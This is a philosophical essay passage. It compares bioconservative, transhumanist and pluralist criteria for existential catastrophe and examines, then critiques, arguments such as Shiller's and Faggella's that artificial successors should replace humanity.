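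Kass agrees with Sandel about the attitude but sees a gap in the argument. Nature's gifts include smallpox, malaria and Alzheimer's disease, and we cannot decide from gratitude alone which gifts to accept and which to fight. Something in human nature can guide us only if it is good as well as given. This is a serious difficulty for Sandel, because when he allows medicine on the grounds that healing lets a child's natural capacities flourish, he already assumes that some parts of our natural condition deserve more respect than others.

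### Keeping responsibility in the world

Hans Jonas, a philosopher who wrote about technology and the environment, asks why there should be human beings in the future at all. Earlier ethics mostly concerned people who were alive at the same time and could make claims on one another. People who do not exist yet cannot make claims, but modern technology can determine whether they ever live. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1980) therefore treats the survival of the species as more than a matter of prudence for people alive today.

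Humans can be responsible for what they do, and Jonas thinks this capacity gives them a duty to ensure that beings who have it continue to exist, since responsibility would otherwise disappear from the world. The duty does not depend on how happy future people would be or on any right of theirs to be born. Theis (2019), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, explains that Jonas grounds this duty in metaphysics because he thinks only metaphysics can justify an "ought" by what exists.

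Jonas's principle requires our actions to be compatible with the permanence of "genuine human life", which means more than survival. A population that lived comfortably for ever but could not take responsibility for anything would not meet this standard. Responsible posthumans are a harder case. transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023) interprets genuine human life as including autonomy, dignity, integrity and vulnerability. If vulnerability is essential, beings that nothing could hurt would not meet the standard, however responsible they were. They would meet it if responsibility were the only requirement, and perhaps some machines would too.

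### The step to catastrophe

These writers were not trying to define existential catastrophe, and most of them were writing about medicine, parenthood or the environment. Their arguments can still supply the parts of a general one:

1. Human worth, or the most important human goods, depend on some feature of human beings, F.
2. Radical change would remove F for good.
3. Nothing that the change brought would make up for the loss of F.
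4. The change would therefore be an existential catastrophe, even if our successors thrived.

The third premise has to mean that the future as a whole would be drastically worse, and not only that something irreplaceable had gone.

| Author | Candidate for F | Premises supported | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukuyama | The combination of traits called Factor X | 1 and part of 2 | Whether the loss would be permanent, and whether gains could outweigh it |
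| Kass | A finite, embodied life of activity that people recognise as their own | 1 and 3, and part of 2 | How much change would be too much |
| Habermas | A beginning in life that nobody else designed | 1 and 3, and 2 for the individual | Whether the species would lose it for good |
| Sandel | Appreciation of life as a gift | 1 | Whether the attitude could recover, and how much its loss would matter |
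| Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* | The capacity for responsibility | 1 and 3 | Which changes would remove it |
| Agar | Human goods that depend on typical human abilities | 1 and 2, and 3 from a human standpoint | Whether the loss is a catastrophe from any other standpoint |

Sandel is furthest from the conclusion. Crooked Timber's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) notes that he is officially only trying to explain why enhancement makes us uneasy, though the reviewer suspects that he wants a prohibition. Habermas goes further than his examples about parents might suggest, holding that life without any moral relations between people would not be worth living. This would support the third premise if designing children destroyed those relations.

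### Finding a feature that fits

To support equal human worth, F must be something every human has. To make radical change a catastrophe, it must also be valuable, and posthumans would have to lack it. It is difficult to find anything that meets all three conditions.

Reason, language and moral choice are valuable, but some humans lack them, which is the familiar objection to essentialism. Posthumans would also probably have more of them than we do. A specifically human set of genes might separate us from posthumans, but it is hard to see why the genes themselves should matter, even if we set aside the biological arguments against a species essence. Fukuyama's combination of traits has the same problem, since some humans lack parts of it and a posthuman might have all of it.

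One traditional answer is that people have equal worth because they belong to a kind whose typical members can reason and choose. On this account, babies and people with severe brain damage have equal worth too. But posthumans would also belong to such a kind, so the answer supports human equality without showing that posthumans would be worth less. The Catholic answer also includes every human being, and it leaves open whether God would give posthumans the same dignity.

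In *Transhumanism*, Bostrom reads Fukuyama as objecting that human enhancement is incompatible with equal legal and political rights, and he rejects this objection. He argues that if a visitor from space had consciousness and moral agency like ours, we would not deny it moral status for lacking a human essence. People already differ greatly in ability yet are equal before the law, and the law could treat enhanced people the same way.

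*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) separates two meanings of dignity. It can mean the moral status that entitles someone to basic respect, or the quality of being worthy, noble or honourable, which people have to different degrees. Bostrom sees no reason why posthumans should lack either, or why giving them moral status should take it from anyone else. Societies have extended full moral status to more people over time, and he thinks they could extend it again.

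This is a strong reply to the claim that posthumans could not have equal worth. It is a weaker reply to Fukuyama's fear about how people would behave, because laws depend on people to enforce them and a much more powerful group might change them. But that danger exists only while enhanced and unenhanced people live together. In the example of the altered families, everybody changes over the same few centuries, so no unenhanced people are left to oppress. Fukuyama's argument may give us good reason to fear the transition, but it does not show that the resulting world would be a catastrophe.

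Kass and Agar avoid much of this difficulty because their arguments are about human goods and do not require F to be universal. Raising children can be a central human good even though many people have no children. This makes their version of the first premise easier to defend, so most of the disagreement is about the other two premises.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

Living longer is a matter of degree. A person who lived for a thousand years would still be mortal and would still have to choose what to do with the time. Kass means his argument to cover modest extensions of life too, and suggests that longer lives may already have delayed maturity in the young. But few people would undo the past century's gains in life expectancy for that reason. If the benefits of finitude fade gradually as lives get longer, Kass needs to explain when the loss becomes a catastrophe.

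Habermas's account has a different problem with permanence. A genetic design is irreversible for the child who has it, but not necessarily for humanity. If a later generation stopped designing its children, they would again begin life undesigned, even if they inherited unusual genes. Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* adds that his case against parental design does not apply to adults who modify their own genes. Under his argument, a society could become posthuman through free adult choices, as long as it did not impose those changes on its children.

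The best defence of the second premise is that people might no longer want to go back. Kass warns that once we regard a transformed nature as normal, we will have forgotten what we lost. He also fears that many individually reasonable choices could make people more alike, leaving less room for greatness, and that technology might make this irreversible. If so, the time to act is before the change, which is one reason some opponents of species-altering technology have proposed a treaty against it. Still, the claim that we would forget is a prediction about people, and successors with better memories and a detailed record of our lives might be less likely to forget than we are.

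The religious version makes the second premise harder to defend. If people keep their dignity in every circumstance, no technology can take it from them. In *Communion and Stewardship* (2004), the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, called it unthinkable that genetic modification could produce a being with essentially new spiritual faculties, because the soul is not a human product. A believer can still think it gravely wrong to redesign people or replace them with machines that have no souls. But the wrong would be violating human dignity or ending human life, not making living people lose their dignity.

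### Whether anything could make up for it

Human nature contains bad traits as well as good ones, as the philosopher Allen Buchanan emphasises in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). People are capable of love and fairness, and also of cruelty and hatred of outsiders. So a trait is not worth keeping just because it belongs to human nature. We need some other standard to decide which traits to keep, and we can apply that standard directly to posthumans.

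Fukuyama answers that the good traits depend on the bad. People who were never violent could not defend themselves, and people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. He thinks evolution has linked our traits so closely that nobody could change one and foresee all the results. Buchanan doubts that the connections are this tight. Some people are much less jealous than others, and they do not obviously love less. Even if Fukuyama is right that the results are unpredictable, this is a reason for caution and does not show that they would be bad. A small, reversible change could be a sensible way to find out.

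To answer Buchanan, Sandel would have to argue that mastery is bad whatever it achieves. Kamm (2006), in *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?*, questions whether a desire for mastery motivates enhancement and whether it could make enhancement impermissible. Parents may simply want their child to be healthy and clever. The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Human Enhancement, Social Solidarity and the Distribution of Responsibility*, accepts that solidarity is valuable but thinks that critics can overestimate its value and that careful planning could protect it. A decline in humility and solidarity could make a society much worse without destroying most of the value of its future.

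Kass argues most directly that other goods could not compensate for what is lost. No music lover, he says, would settle for a pill that gave the pleasure of Mozart without the music. If posthumans had only pleasant feelings, their happiness would not replace the love, learning and achievement they had lost. He also asks whether we would want to live in the society of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, even as members of the highest caste. Bostrom replies that Huxley's rulers use technology to cripple people's moral and intellectual capacities, whereas transhumanists want to increase them. Posthumans with greater capacities could write music as well as enjoy it. Kass's argument is convincing against a future of contented passivity, but the altered families' future is not like that.

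To call that future a catastrophe, Kass has to claim that ageing and the replacement of each generation by the next are worth more than anything the descendants could gain. He gives good reasons to think that people would miss something, but much weaker reasons to think that this loss outweighs the gains. Agar does not have to make this comparison from a neutral standpoint, because humans can judge the future a terrible loss by their own values even if the descendants, judging by theirs, are glad that it happened. This gives humans a reason not to start moving toward that future. Whether the result is also an existential catastrophe depends on whether the value of humanity's future means its value by human standards, which the standard definitions do not specify.

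The capacity for responsibility, which Jonas wants to preserve, seems the hardest feature to replace with other goods. It is hard to imagine what would make the future worthwhile if nobody could take responsibility for anything, and many transhumanists would agree. But successors who reason, keep promises and care for their children would still have this capacity. A bioconservative who objects to them therefore needs some further feature, such as finitude or an undesigned birth, and has to defend the claim that nothing could compensate for losing it.

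The bioconservative criterion can be reconstructed from these arguments, though no one who makes them states it in this form. On this criterion, a future is an existential catastrophe, even if our successors thrive, if it permanently removes a feature of human nature on which human worth or the most important human goods depend and nothing else in that future makes up for the loss.

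## The transhumanist account and the question of successors

Transhumanists think human nature is unfinished and that much of what could make the future valuable lies beyond it. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) calls human nature "a half-baked beginning" that people can learn to reshape. On this account, the future's value depends on which capacities and experiences exist, whatever species has them. Transhumanists disagree about whether the beings who have them must include us, or anyone who carries on from us.

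### Values beyond the human range

Chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy, and Bostrom thinks we may be equally unable to understand what posthumans would care about. Human lives last seven or eight decades, our senses miss infrared light and radio signals, and our usual level of happiness seems to depend largely on our genes. The thoughts, feelings and activities open to us are presumably a tiny part of what is possible, and some of the rest may be extremely valuable.

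In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one of three general capacities far beyond what any current human could attain without new technology. These are the capacities to stay healthy and active, to think, and to respond emotionally to life. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people now alive, some way of becoming posthuman could be good. He also expects that some posthuman lives would be wretched.

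Part of Bostrom's evidence is that people already want more of these capacities. In one survey he cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64% said that reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise, and a life without smoking, alcohol or stress. He suspects that many people who name a lower age assume their health would fail.

This supports wanting a longer healthy life, but it says little about lives very different from ours. Bostrom offers an analogy for those. A sage from a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and a sea stretching to the horizon. The tribe could reasonably suppose that so large a country holds great riches, but also deserts and new diseases. It therefore has a good reason to send explorers and a much weaker one to abandon the valley.

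Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, objects that the concept of posthumanity is unintelligible and so has no moral force. Bostrom's essays contain a partial answer, taken from David Lewis's theory of value. On this theory, something is a value for you if you would want to want it after becoming perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible. Some posthuman goods could therefore already be values for us, although we cannot yet appreciate them. But we would have to become acquainted with these goods to find out which ones are values for us.

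Agar thinks humans may rightly value ways of living that have no value for posthumans. He would say that posthuman goods, in turn, might be good only for posthumans. Bostrom considers a similar objection, that becoming posthuman would benefit a person no more than turning into a rhododendron would benefit a clover. He replies that many of our interests last only as long as we stay as we are. People have reason to sleep because they are human, but that gives them no reason to avoid becoming someone who does not need sleep.

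The reply works less well for raising children, because many parents would see no longer caring about it as a loss in itself. Bostrom accepts that individuals can have unconditional interests of this kind, and gives the example of a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who does not want him to become posthuman. He denies that human nature gives everyone such interests. Like Buchanan, he does not think a trait is good just because it is part of human nature.

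### Why staying human could be a catastrophe

The core transhumanist value, for Bostrom, is having the opportunity to explore these other ways of living. Extinction would end that opportunity, and so would any permanent loss of the ability to develop further. This gives an argument that a future can be an existential catastrophe even if humans survive in comfort:

1. Some posthuman ways of living are far more valuable than any human way of living.
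2. Humanity could reach them.
3. Humanity's potential includes the value of everything it could reach.
4. Permanently failing to reach them would therefore destroy most of humanity's potential.

Bostrom's essays support a weaker version of the first premise, that there is a serious possibility of something very precious outside the human range. That possibility may be enough if potential means expected value. Suppose that a future of unaltered humans is worth 1 unit, and that posthuman lives have a 10% chance of making the future worth 20 units and a 90% chance of making no difference. If posthuman lives remain possible, the future has an expected value of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1, or 2.9 units. Permanently preventing them would lose about 66% of that value, which is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 90%. Greaves considers both thresholds reasonable.

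The result depends on how risky the attempt is. If trying to become posthuman also carried a 30% chance of extinction, the expected value would fall to about 2 units, and closing off that path would lose only about half of it. Bostrom therefore makes safety from existential risk the most basic requirement of the transhumanist project, ahead of technological progress.

Bostrom also compares becoming posthuman with growing up. He argues that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would see a failure to do so as a misfortune, as we do when a child fails to develop adult abilities. The blogger Scott Alexander used the same image in an October 2026 open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes Alexander as writing that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".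 The comparison assumes part of what it is meant to support, because we know from experience that adult life is worth growing into, but nobody has experienced posthuman life.

### Becoming posthuman or making way for AI

Bostrom wants people alive today to have the chance to become posthuman. About 150,000 people die every day without that chance, and he counts this as a reason to develop the technology quickly, other things being equal. He thinks everyone should have access to it and be free to stay as they are if they prefer.

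He thinks a person could survive very large changes, especially if they came gradually and by choice, added to existing abilities instead of replacing them, and left memories and relationships intact. But he also says we might prefer future people to be posthuman simply because their lives would be better. That reason does not require anyone now alive to become posthuman and, taken alone, leads towards the view of a second group, who accept or welcome the replacement of humanity by AI.

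In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. He later wrote that we should give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk that succession by AI is inevitable and that people should plan for it instead of fearing it. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls that Google co-founder Larry Page went further at a 2015 birthday party for Elon Musk, arguing that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

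Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the audience. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and create kinds of value we could never imagine. Shapiro, a former believer who now disagrees, reports in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that Faggella sees a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

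Not everyone who hopes for posthumans agrees with Faggella. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, contrasts people who want posthumans to be transformed versions of us with those who want independent AIs to displace us. Torres thinks both groups favour human extinction, because posthumans who ran the world would have no use for ordinary humans and would want the resources that humans consume. Someone can hope for posthumans and reject this prediction about how they would behave. If the prediction is correct, though, the freedom to stay human that Bostrom promises would not last long.

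The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, says that few people believe AI should replace us, but that those who do hold positions of great influence. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the view appeals to people because thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and it hurts less if our replacement seems heroic, desirable or inevitable. This may explain why some people find the view attractive, but it does not show whether the arguments for it are sound.

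### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives one of the most explicit arguments. Its steps are:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and arbitrary prejudice.
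3. These beings could therefore have much better lives than humans do, and would make better use of the same land, energy and materials.
4. We should make future generations much better off whenever this costs us comparatively little, even if different beings will exist as a result.
5. Humanity could come to an end at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
6. We should therefore bring about our own extinction and leave our resources to artificial successors.

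Under Shiller's proposal, each generation would have fewer children than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He does not propose killing anyone or forcing anyone to remain childless. He concludes that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but leaves open whether refusing would be wrong.

The fourth premise is the argument's main moral claim. Shiller defends it with a principle that he expects more people to accept, that we should not enrich ourselves slightly when future generations would suffer greatly for it. Climate change is the usual example. But a different climate policy would also lead to different people being born, so those who suffer under the bad policy would never have existed under the good one. If the bad policy is still wrong, it must be because we chose a future with less well-being when a better one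 was available, since the policy did not make those particular people worse off. Shiller thinks we should choose artificial descendants over human ones for the same reason.

One can resist Shiller's argument by holding, as Roberts allows, that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who bears it exists in that outcome. If humanity continues and nobody makes the happier artificial beings, nobody in that future has lost anything. But the people born under the bad climate policy have not lost anything either, provided their lives are worth living. Anyone who answers Shiller this way needs another explanation of what is wrong with the policy.

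Shiller considers three objections. Some people think that imperfections give life depth. He replies that designers could include whichever imperfections do, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us the ideal amount of misery. Others would rather improve humans than replace them. He thinks it would probably be easier to design good lives from scratch than to repair ours, and that even perfected humans would still need food and space. The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial beings could vary far more than we do, and that a few small human communities could remain if diversity required it.

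That concession weakens the case for complete extinction. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession* makes a similar one about forests. The commenter would happily replace many forests with ones where bears and wolves never attack people, but not all of them, because variety has value too.

The fifth premise is also doubtful. Many people make having children and grandchildren a central aim of their lives, and the last generations would have to give it up. Shiller could find some support in Danaher, who argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that our lives gain meaning from human-like lives that continue after we die, and that artificial offspring could provide these. But this is a reason to create artificial offspring, not to stop having human children. And if people remain free to have children, as Shiller accepts, humanity will go extinct only if almost everyone chooses not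 to. He could still maintain that this would be the best choice, but he could not defend imposing it on those who disagree.

Shiller acknowledges that his argument can also be read as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He considers it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious.

### Wealth with nobody to enjoy it

A successor without consciousness could be rich and inventive but still have no value. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how competition might produce one. Uploaded minds begin by renting a specialised module to do their accounts, then another to put their thoughts into words, and finally one to make decisions about their lives. Those who prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, and competitors gradually displace them. In the end there may be no minds like ours left, only modules and vast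 colonies of modules that feel nothing, even though the economy still grows.

Bostrom objects to the lack of feeling, not to the machines, because he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon.

Most successionists can agree that a worthy successor must be conscious. Faggella holds this view because he wants consciousness to be passed on. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander also looks for distinct individuals, and for art, philosophy and curiosity beyond what a machine needs to reach its goals. A researcher at the New York symposium was less demanding. He told Vox's reporter that he could accept human extinction because AIs had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. A civilisation of unconscious machines would pass that test, which is a good reason to reject the test.

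The practical difficulty is telling whether a successor is conscious. Shiller suggests judging artificial minds as we judge animals: if they behave as we do because of similar mental processes, they probably have similar experiences. Alexander is less confident because human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, which AIs lack and may not need. Behaviour is also weaker evidence when a machine has learned to imitate conscious beings.

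As long as we don't know whether the machines would be conscious, dying out risks a permanent loss, while waiting risks only postponing a good future. *Epistle to the Successor*, addressed to a future AI, makes a related argument for keeping humans alive: a more knowledgeable civilisation may discover reasons to value them that nobody has thought of yet. Shiller's small human communities would preserve that option with little sacrifice, provided they had enough power to act on what they learned.

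### Competition after the handover

Even conscious successors might not remain worth having. In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers are conscious but do nothing except intense, repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. Humour, friendship, play and art have disappeared because they no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom explains why this could happen even though our own history went better. Most people today do not try to have as many descendants as possible. If they did, many more men would donate to sperm banks. Human reproduction is also slow, so for two centuries the economy has grown faster than the population and average incomes have risen. A population of uploads or AIs might double in days and keep growing until the average income was barely enough to live on. Beings who still enjoyed life might survive as a shrinking minority, but Bostrom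 would count this as a disaster too, because the rest would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

He argues only that no one is justified in ruling this outcome out, not that it will happen. If evolution tends that way, he thinks only a world order with a single highest decision-making power could prevent it. Such a power could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that enjoy their lives, whereas a country that did so alone would lose ground to less scrupulous rivals.

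Shiller's second premise, that we can design good successors, is therefore not enough. His argument depends on a good future that lasts for many generations, and competition could change the successors' descendants. Successionists can rightly answer that enhanced humans and uploads would face the same pressure. The danger is thus a reason to settle how the future will be governed before handing it to anybody, rather than a reason to prefer humans to AIs as such.

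The scenario is more damaging to Page's reported appeal to cosmic evolution. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would think their victory good. Successionists also cannot assume that more intelligent beings will have better values. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a successor could surpass us in every science and care about nothing worthwhile.

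### Taking the human side

Page reportedly accused Musk of "speciesism" for preferring humans even to successors that are conscious, kind and certain to remain so, and Shiller compares attachment to our species with biases in favour of one's own sex or race. The comparison has some force, because many people justify putting humans before other animals by pointing to human capacities. *Superhuman Moral Standing* explores the implication that if humans matter more because they have richer pleasures, beings with far richer pleasures might matter more than humans. The same would hold for a ranking based on the ability to reason.

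The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He thought that humans are important to us, though nothing is important to the universe, which has no point of view. He also thought we could give "it's a human being" as a reason without first showing that humans score highest on some scale. He imagined benevolent, well-informed aliens who concluded that this part of the universe would never improve until humans were removed. If someone argued that we should therefore help the aliens, Williams thought it would be appropriate to ask whose side that person was on.

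A successionist might object that white supremacists also ask whose side people are on. But racism wrongs people who already exist, and if we decline to create a superior species, none of its members exist to be wronged. Partiality toward humans is easiest to defend before successors exist, and much harder afterwards. If conscious AIs already existed, loyalty to humans would not justify enslaving or destroying them. It could still justify refusing to die out for their benefit, just as parents may refuse to give up their child for a more gifted one.

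Williams's argument gives humans a reason to oppose their extinction in favour of better beings, whether or not it would make the world worse. This will not satisfy utilitarians, who count everyone's happiness equally. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might therefore risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, take a position between Williams and the utilitarians. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them, but that if extinction became unavoidable, an artificial successor might preserve some of that value and hand it on.

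One can condemn replacement by force without appealing to partiality. Bostrom imagines that we could either let the existing population live or painlessly kill everyone and replace them with six billion very similar new people. Total well-being might be the same, but he thinks we ought to resist the replacement strongly because it would involve six billion involuntary deaths and people are not disposable. He applies the same reasoning to replacement by posthumans. Shiller can agree, since his proposal excludes coercion, but the objection applies to anyone who would accept a violent takeover by a good enough successor.

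### The transhumanist criterion

The premises of the transhumanists discussed here support counting a future as an existential catastrophe if it permanently prevents most of the valuable capacities and experiences within humanity's reach, including those beyond the present human range, whether or not *Homo sapiens* survives. None of them states the criterion in these words.

Shiller and Faggella, like those who want present people and their values carried forward, would call a world of unconscious machines an existential catastrophe. Both groups would say the same of a world in which people could never develop beyond their present limits. They differ over a world in which humans have peacefully died out and conscious AIs thrive. For Shiller and Faggella, this could be humanity's greatest success. The other group would first ask whether anyone had the chance to become posthuman, and whether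 the AIs continued anything that people cared about. If the answer to both was no, they could call it a catastrophe, because they think part of the value humanity could have achieved was value for us and for those who carry on from us. Bostrom's essays do not settle the matter, because he makes wide access to the chance to become posthuman a condition of fully realising the transhumanist ideal, but does not say how much of the future's value would be lost without it.

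## Pluralist accounts of human nature and human good

Pluralism about human nature and pluralism about the human good are separate views. A follower of Aquinas can believe in a single human essence and still think that monks, parents and explorers all live well. Pluralism about human nature makes it harder to say when humanity has ended, but of the two views, only pluralism about the good gives a reason to call one future a catastrophe and another a success.

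### Several things called human nature

David Hull argued against a human essence in 1986 on the grounds that evolution needs variation. He accepted that all members of a species might occasionally share a trait that no other species has, but thought this rare and temporary. A child born without such a trait would still be human, because her parents were human.

Someone who believes in essences might settle for a looser test that counts an animal as human if it has enough of the traits on a list. Hull replied that biologists who look only at which traits occur together can divide organisms into species in indefinitely many ways. He also asked why people must be essentially the same to have human rights. Fukuyama's Factor X relies on the assumption that they must be.

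Machery accepts these arguments against a human essence, but thinks that the evolved traits typical of humans are enough to count as human nature. Critics may object that this is not really human nature, since it neither defines human beings nor separates them from other animals. Machery answers that the concept is still useful. If prejudice against outsiders is part of human nature, for example, then most people have it, evolution helps to explain why, and social learning alone is not a full explanation.

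This defends the concept well for scientific purposes, but nobody can use a list of typical traits to decide who would still be human after those traits had changed. Even the contents of the list depend on its purpose. Machery leaves out any trait that differs between men and women because he wants a concept that picks out similarities, but he concedes that a list that included them would also be coherent.

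Kronfeldner (2018), in *What's Left of Human Nature?*, finds Machery's definition too broad, because cultures evolve as well as bodies. She argues that different sciences need different concepts, and that "human nature" can refer to at least three things:

- The descriptive nature is the way of life typical of humans, including language, tool use and walking upright.
- The explanatory nature is what humans typically inherit biologically, such as genes, that helps to produce this way of life.
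- The classificatory nature is whatever decides whether an individual counts as human. For today's biologists, this is descent from other humans.

Essentialists expected a single trait to be typical of humans, inborn, and what makes them human, and since Aristotle philosophers have often thought reason was that trait. In *Being Human is a Kaleidoscopic Affair* (2024), Kronfeldner replies that a trait can have one of these features without the others. Writing is typical of humans today, but nobody inherits it biologically, and a person who cannot write is no less human. She thinks nothing in the world gives one of these three concepts of human nature priority over the others, "except by fiat".

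Whether the altered families' descendants are human depends on whether we judge by way of life, genes or descent. They have new senses and much longer lives, so the typical human way of life has changed, and so have the genes that help to produce it. But they all have human ancestors, so by descent they may still be human.

Descent also leaves the question open, because every species descends from an earlier one, and somebody has to decide where one stops and the next begins. Kronfeldner notes that researchers have moved the starting date of *Homo sapiens* back and forth, partly according to how inclusive they wanted the human past to be. If the species ended gradually, dating its end would leave just as much room for choice.

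People also have to choose what kind of group they mean by "human." Kronfeldner allows that the word can refer to a social group of beings who are able to treat one another as morality requires. A humanoid from a science fiction film might belong to this group.

Humanity would clearly have ended if everyone died and left no successors. If there are successors, biologists can establish their ancestry, their genes and whether they could have children with people alive today. But these facts don't settle whether humanity has ended until people decide which of them matter.

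Kronfeldner would prefer to stop using the term "human nature" because people have often used it to dehumanize others. The same danger exists in this debate. If the neighbours of the first altered families came to believe that the children were the beginning of humanity's end, they might well treat them as enemies.

Kronfeldner keeps the question of how humans should live separate from her three scientific concepts. A pluralist therefore needs an account of what is good before calling any of these futures a catastrophe.

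### Projects that need heirs

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit assumed that we can often rank whole futures as better or worse, even if they contain entirely different people living in very different conditions. Adams (1989), discussing the book, finds this very questionable and starts instead from what people are already doing. He describes the future of humanity as a "network of overlapping projects". People pursue a more just and peaceful society, do science and philosophy, carry on their own traditions, and raise children who will raise children of their own. A physicist and a grandmother teaching a Welsh lullaby both contribute to this network, although neither has to care about the other's part.

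Adams thinks we owe the project some loyalty, and that visitors from another planet who understood it would owe it respect. Bostrom infers that Adams's view gives us a strong reason to avoid existential catastrophe, which would end or drastically limit the project. Adams would measure the loss by more than how many people might have lived and how well. He compares humanity's history to a single life. People care about the shape of their whole lives and how each part connects with what came before, as well as how good each moment is.

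Torres describes a related argument that extinction would be bad because it would leave important work unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. But many of Adams's projects, such as music and raising children, have no end point, and what matters is that somebody carries them on.

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, explains why this matters so much to people. On his account, valuing something, such as a friendship, involves believing that it is valuable, feeling joy or distress at how it goes, thinking these feelings are fitting, and seeing reasons to act for its sake. He thinks valuing a thing is closely tied to wanting it to last. But people die, so they join traditions, which exist to preserve what people value for longer than one lifetime.

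To show how much people rely on humanity outliving them, Scheffler asks us to imagine living a normal lifespan but knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He expects few of us would be indifferent just because we would already be dead. Many activities would also lose their point. Cancer researchers accept that a cure may come after their own deaths, but they would have much less reason to carry on if there would soon be no patients.

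Part of the horror of human extinction is that the people we love would die early. Scheffler sets this aside by considering P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can live out a normal life, but there will be no next generation. He still expects widespread apathy and despair, and concludes that people depend on the survival of humanity as such, as well as that of their own families and nations.

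Scheffler admits that these are conjectures. People who had always known that they were the last generation might adapt to that knowledge, as we adapt to our own mortality. Scheffler finds this hard to believe, but he can appeal only to what seems plausible to him.

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about humanity's future come from attachments we already have, such as love of humanity, rather than from a duty to promote the good. Wallace, discussing the book, argues that people love humanity as a species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings over its history, and not merely as a biological species.

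### From projects to a criterion

Neither Adams nor Scheffler offers a test for existential catastrophe, but their arguments suggest asking whether the future will include the different kinds of people that different projects depend on. A scholar of the Talmud hopes for students who will argue about the text, a jazz trumpeter hopes for listeners, and a family restoring a forest hopes that somebody will want to walk in it. If everyone in the future lived in the same way, however well, most of these hopes would go unfulfilled.

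Another reason to value different ways of life does not depend on anyone's existing attachments. Nobody can live every good life. A hermit cannot also raise a large family, so both kinds of life can exist only if different people live them. If both are good, a future with room for only one of them has lost something, even if everyone in it is happy.

The heirs also need the power to change what they inherit. One of the projects Adams discusses is the hope for a more just society, which people cannot pass on while forbidding change. Scheffler describes the members of a tradition as custodians of values that will one day belong to others. If those others could never question the values, it is hard to see how the values would be theirs. Kronfeldner adds that people's beliefs about human nature affect their behavior, so they partly make their own nature by arguing about it.

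The following criterion is a reconstruction that none of these writers states. A future is an existential catastrophe if the range of worthwhile forms of life open to humanity and people's power to choose among and revise them both permanently collapse.

"Humanity" here means the people alive now and whoever carries on their projects. A form of life is open if people could realistically take it up, whether or not anyone is living it now. A permanent caste system that assigned each child at birth to one of a thousand occupations would therefore not offer a wide range of open lives, because each person could live only the one assigned to them. Extinction meets the criterion because it leaves nobody with any life to choose. The loss of a single language or religion does not, though how much has to disappear before the range has collapsed is a matter of judgement.

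### A world with one way of life

Suppose that over several centuries everyone comes to live in small farming towns that share a language, a faith and a calendar of festivals. People move there freely because the towns are pleasant, and their descendants are content.

Whether this is a catastrophe depends on what would happen to a girl in one of the towns who wanted something else. If she can read about other ways of life, say openly that she prefers one of them, leave with some friends, and get enough land to try it, then many forms of life are still open, and people have stopped wanting most of them. A pluralist may be sad that so many traditions have gone, but this is not an existential catastrophe under the criterion.

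Now suppose the founders burned the old libraries and edited their children's genes so that none of their descendants would ever feel restless. Nobody after the founders can choose freely as they did, so this is a catastrophe under the criterion, even if each generation is happier than the last.

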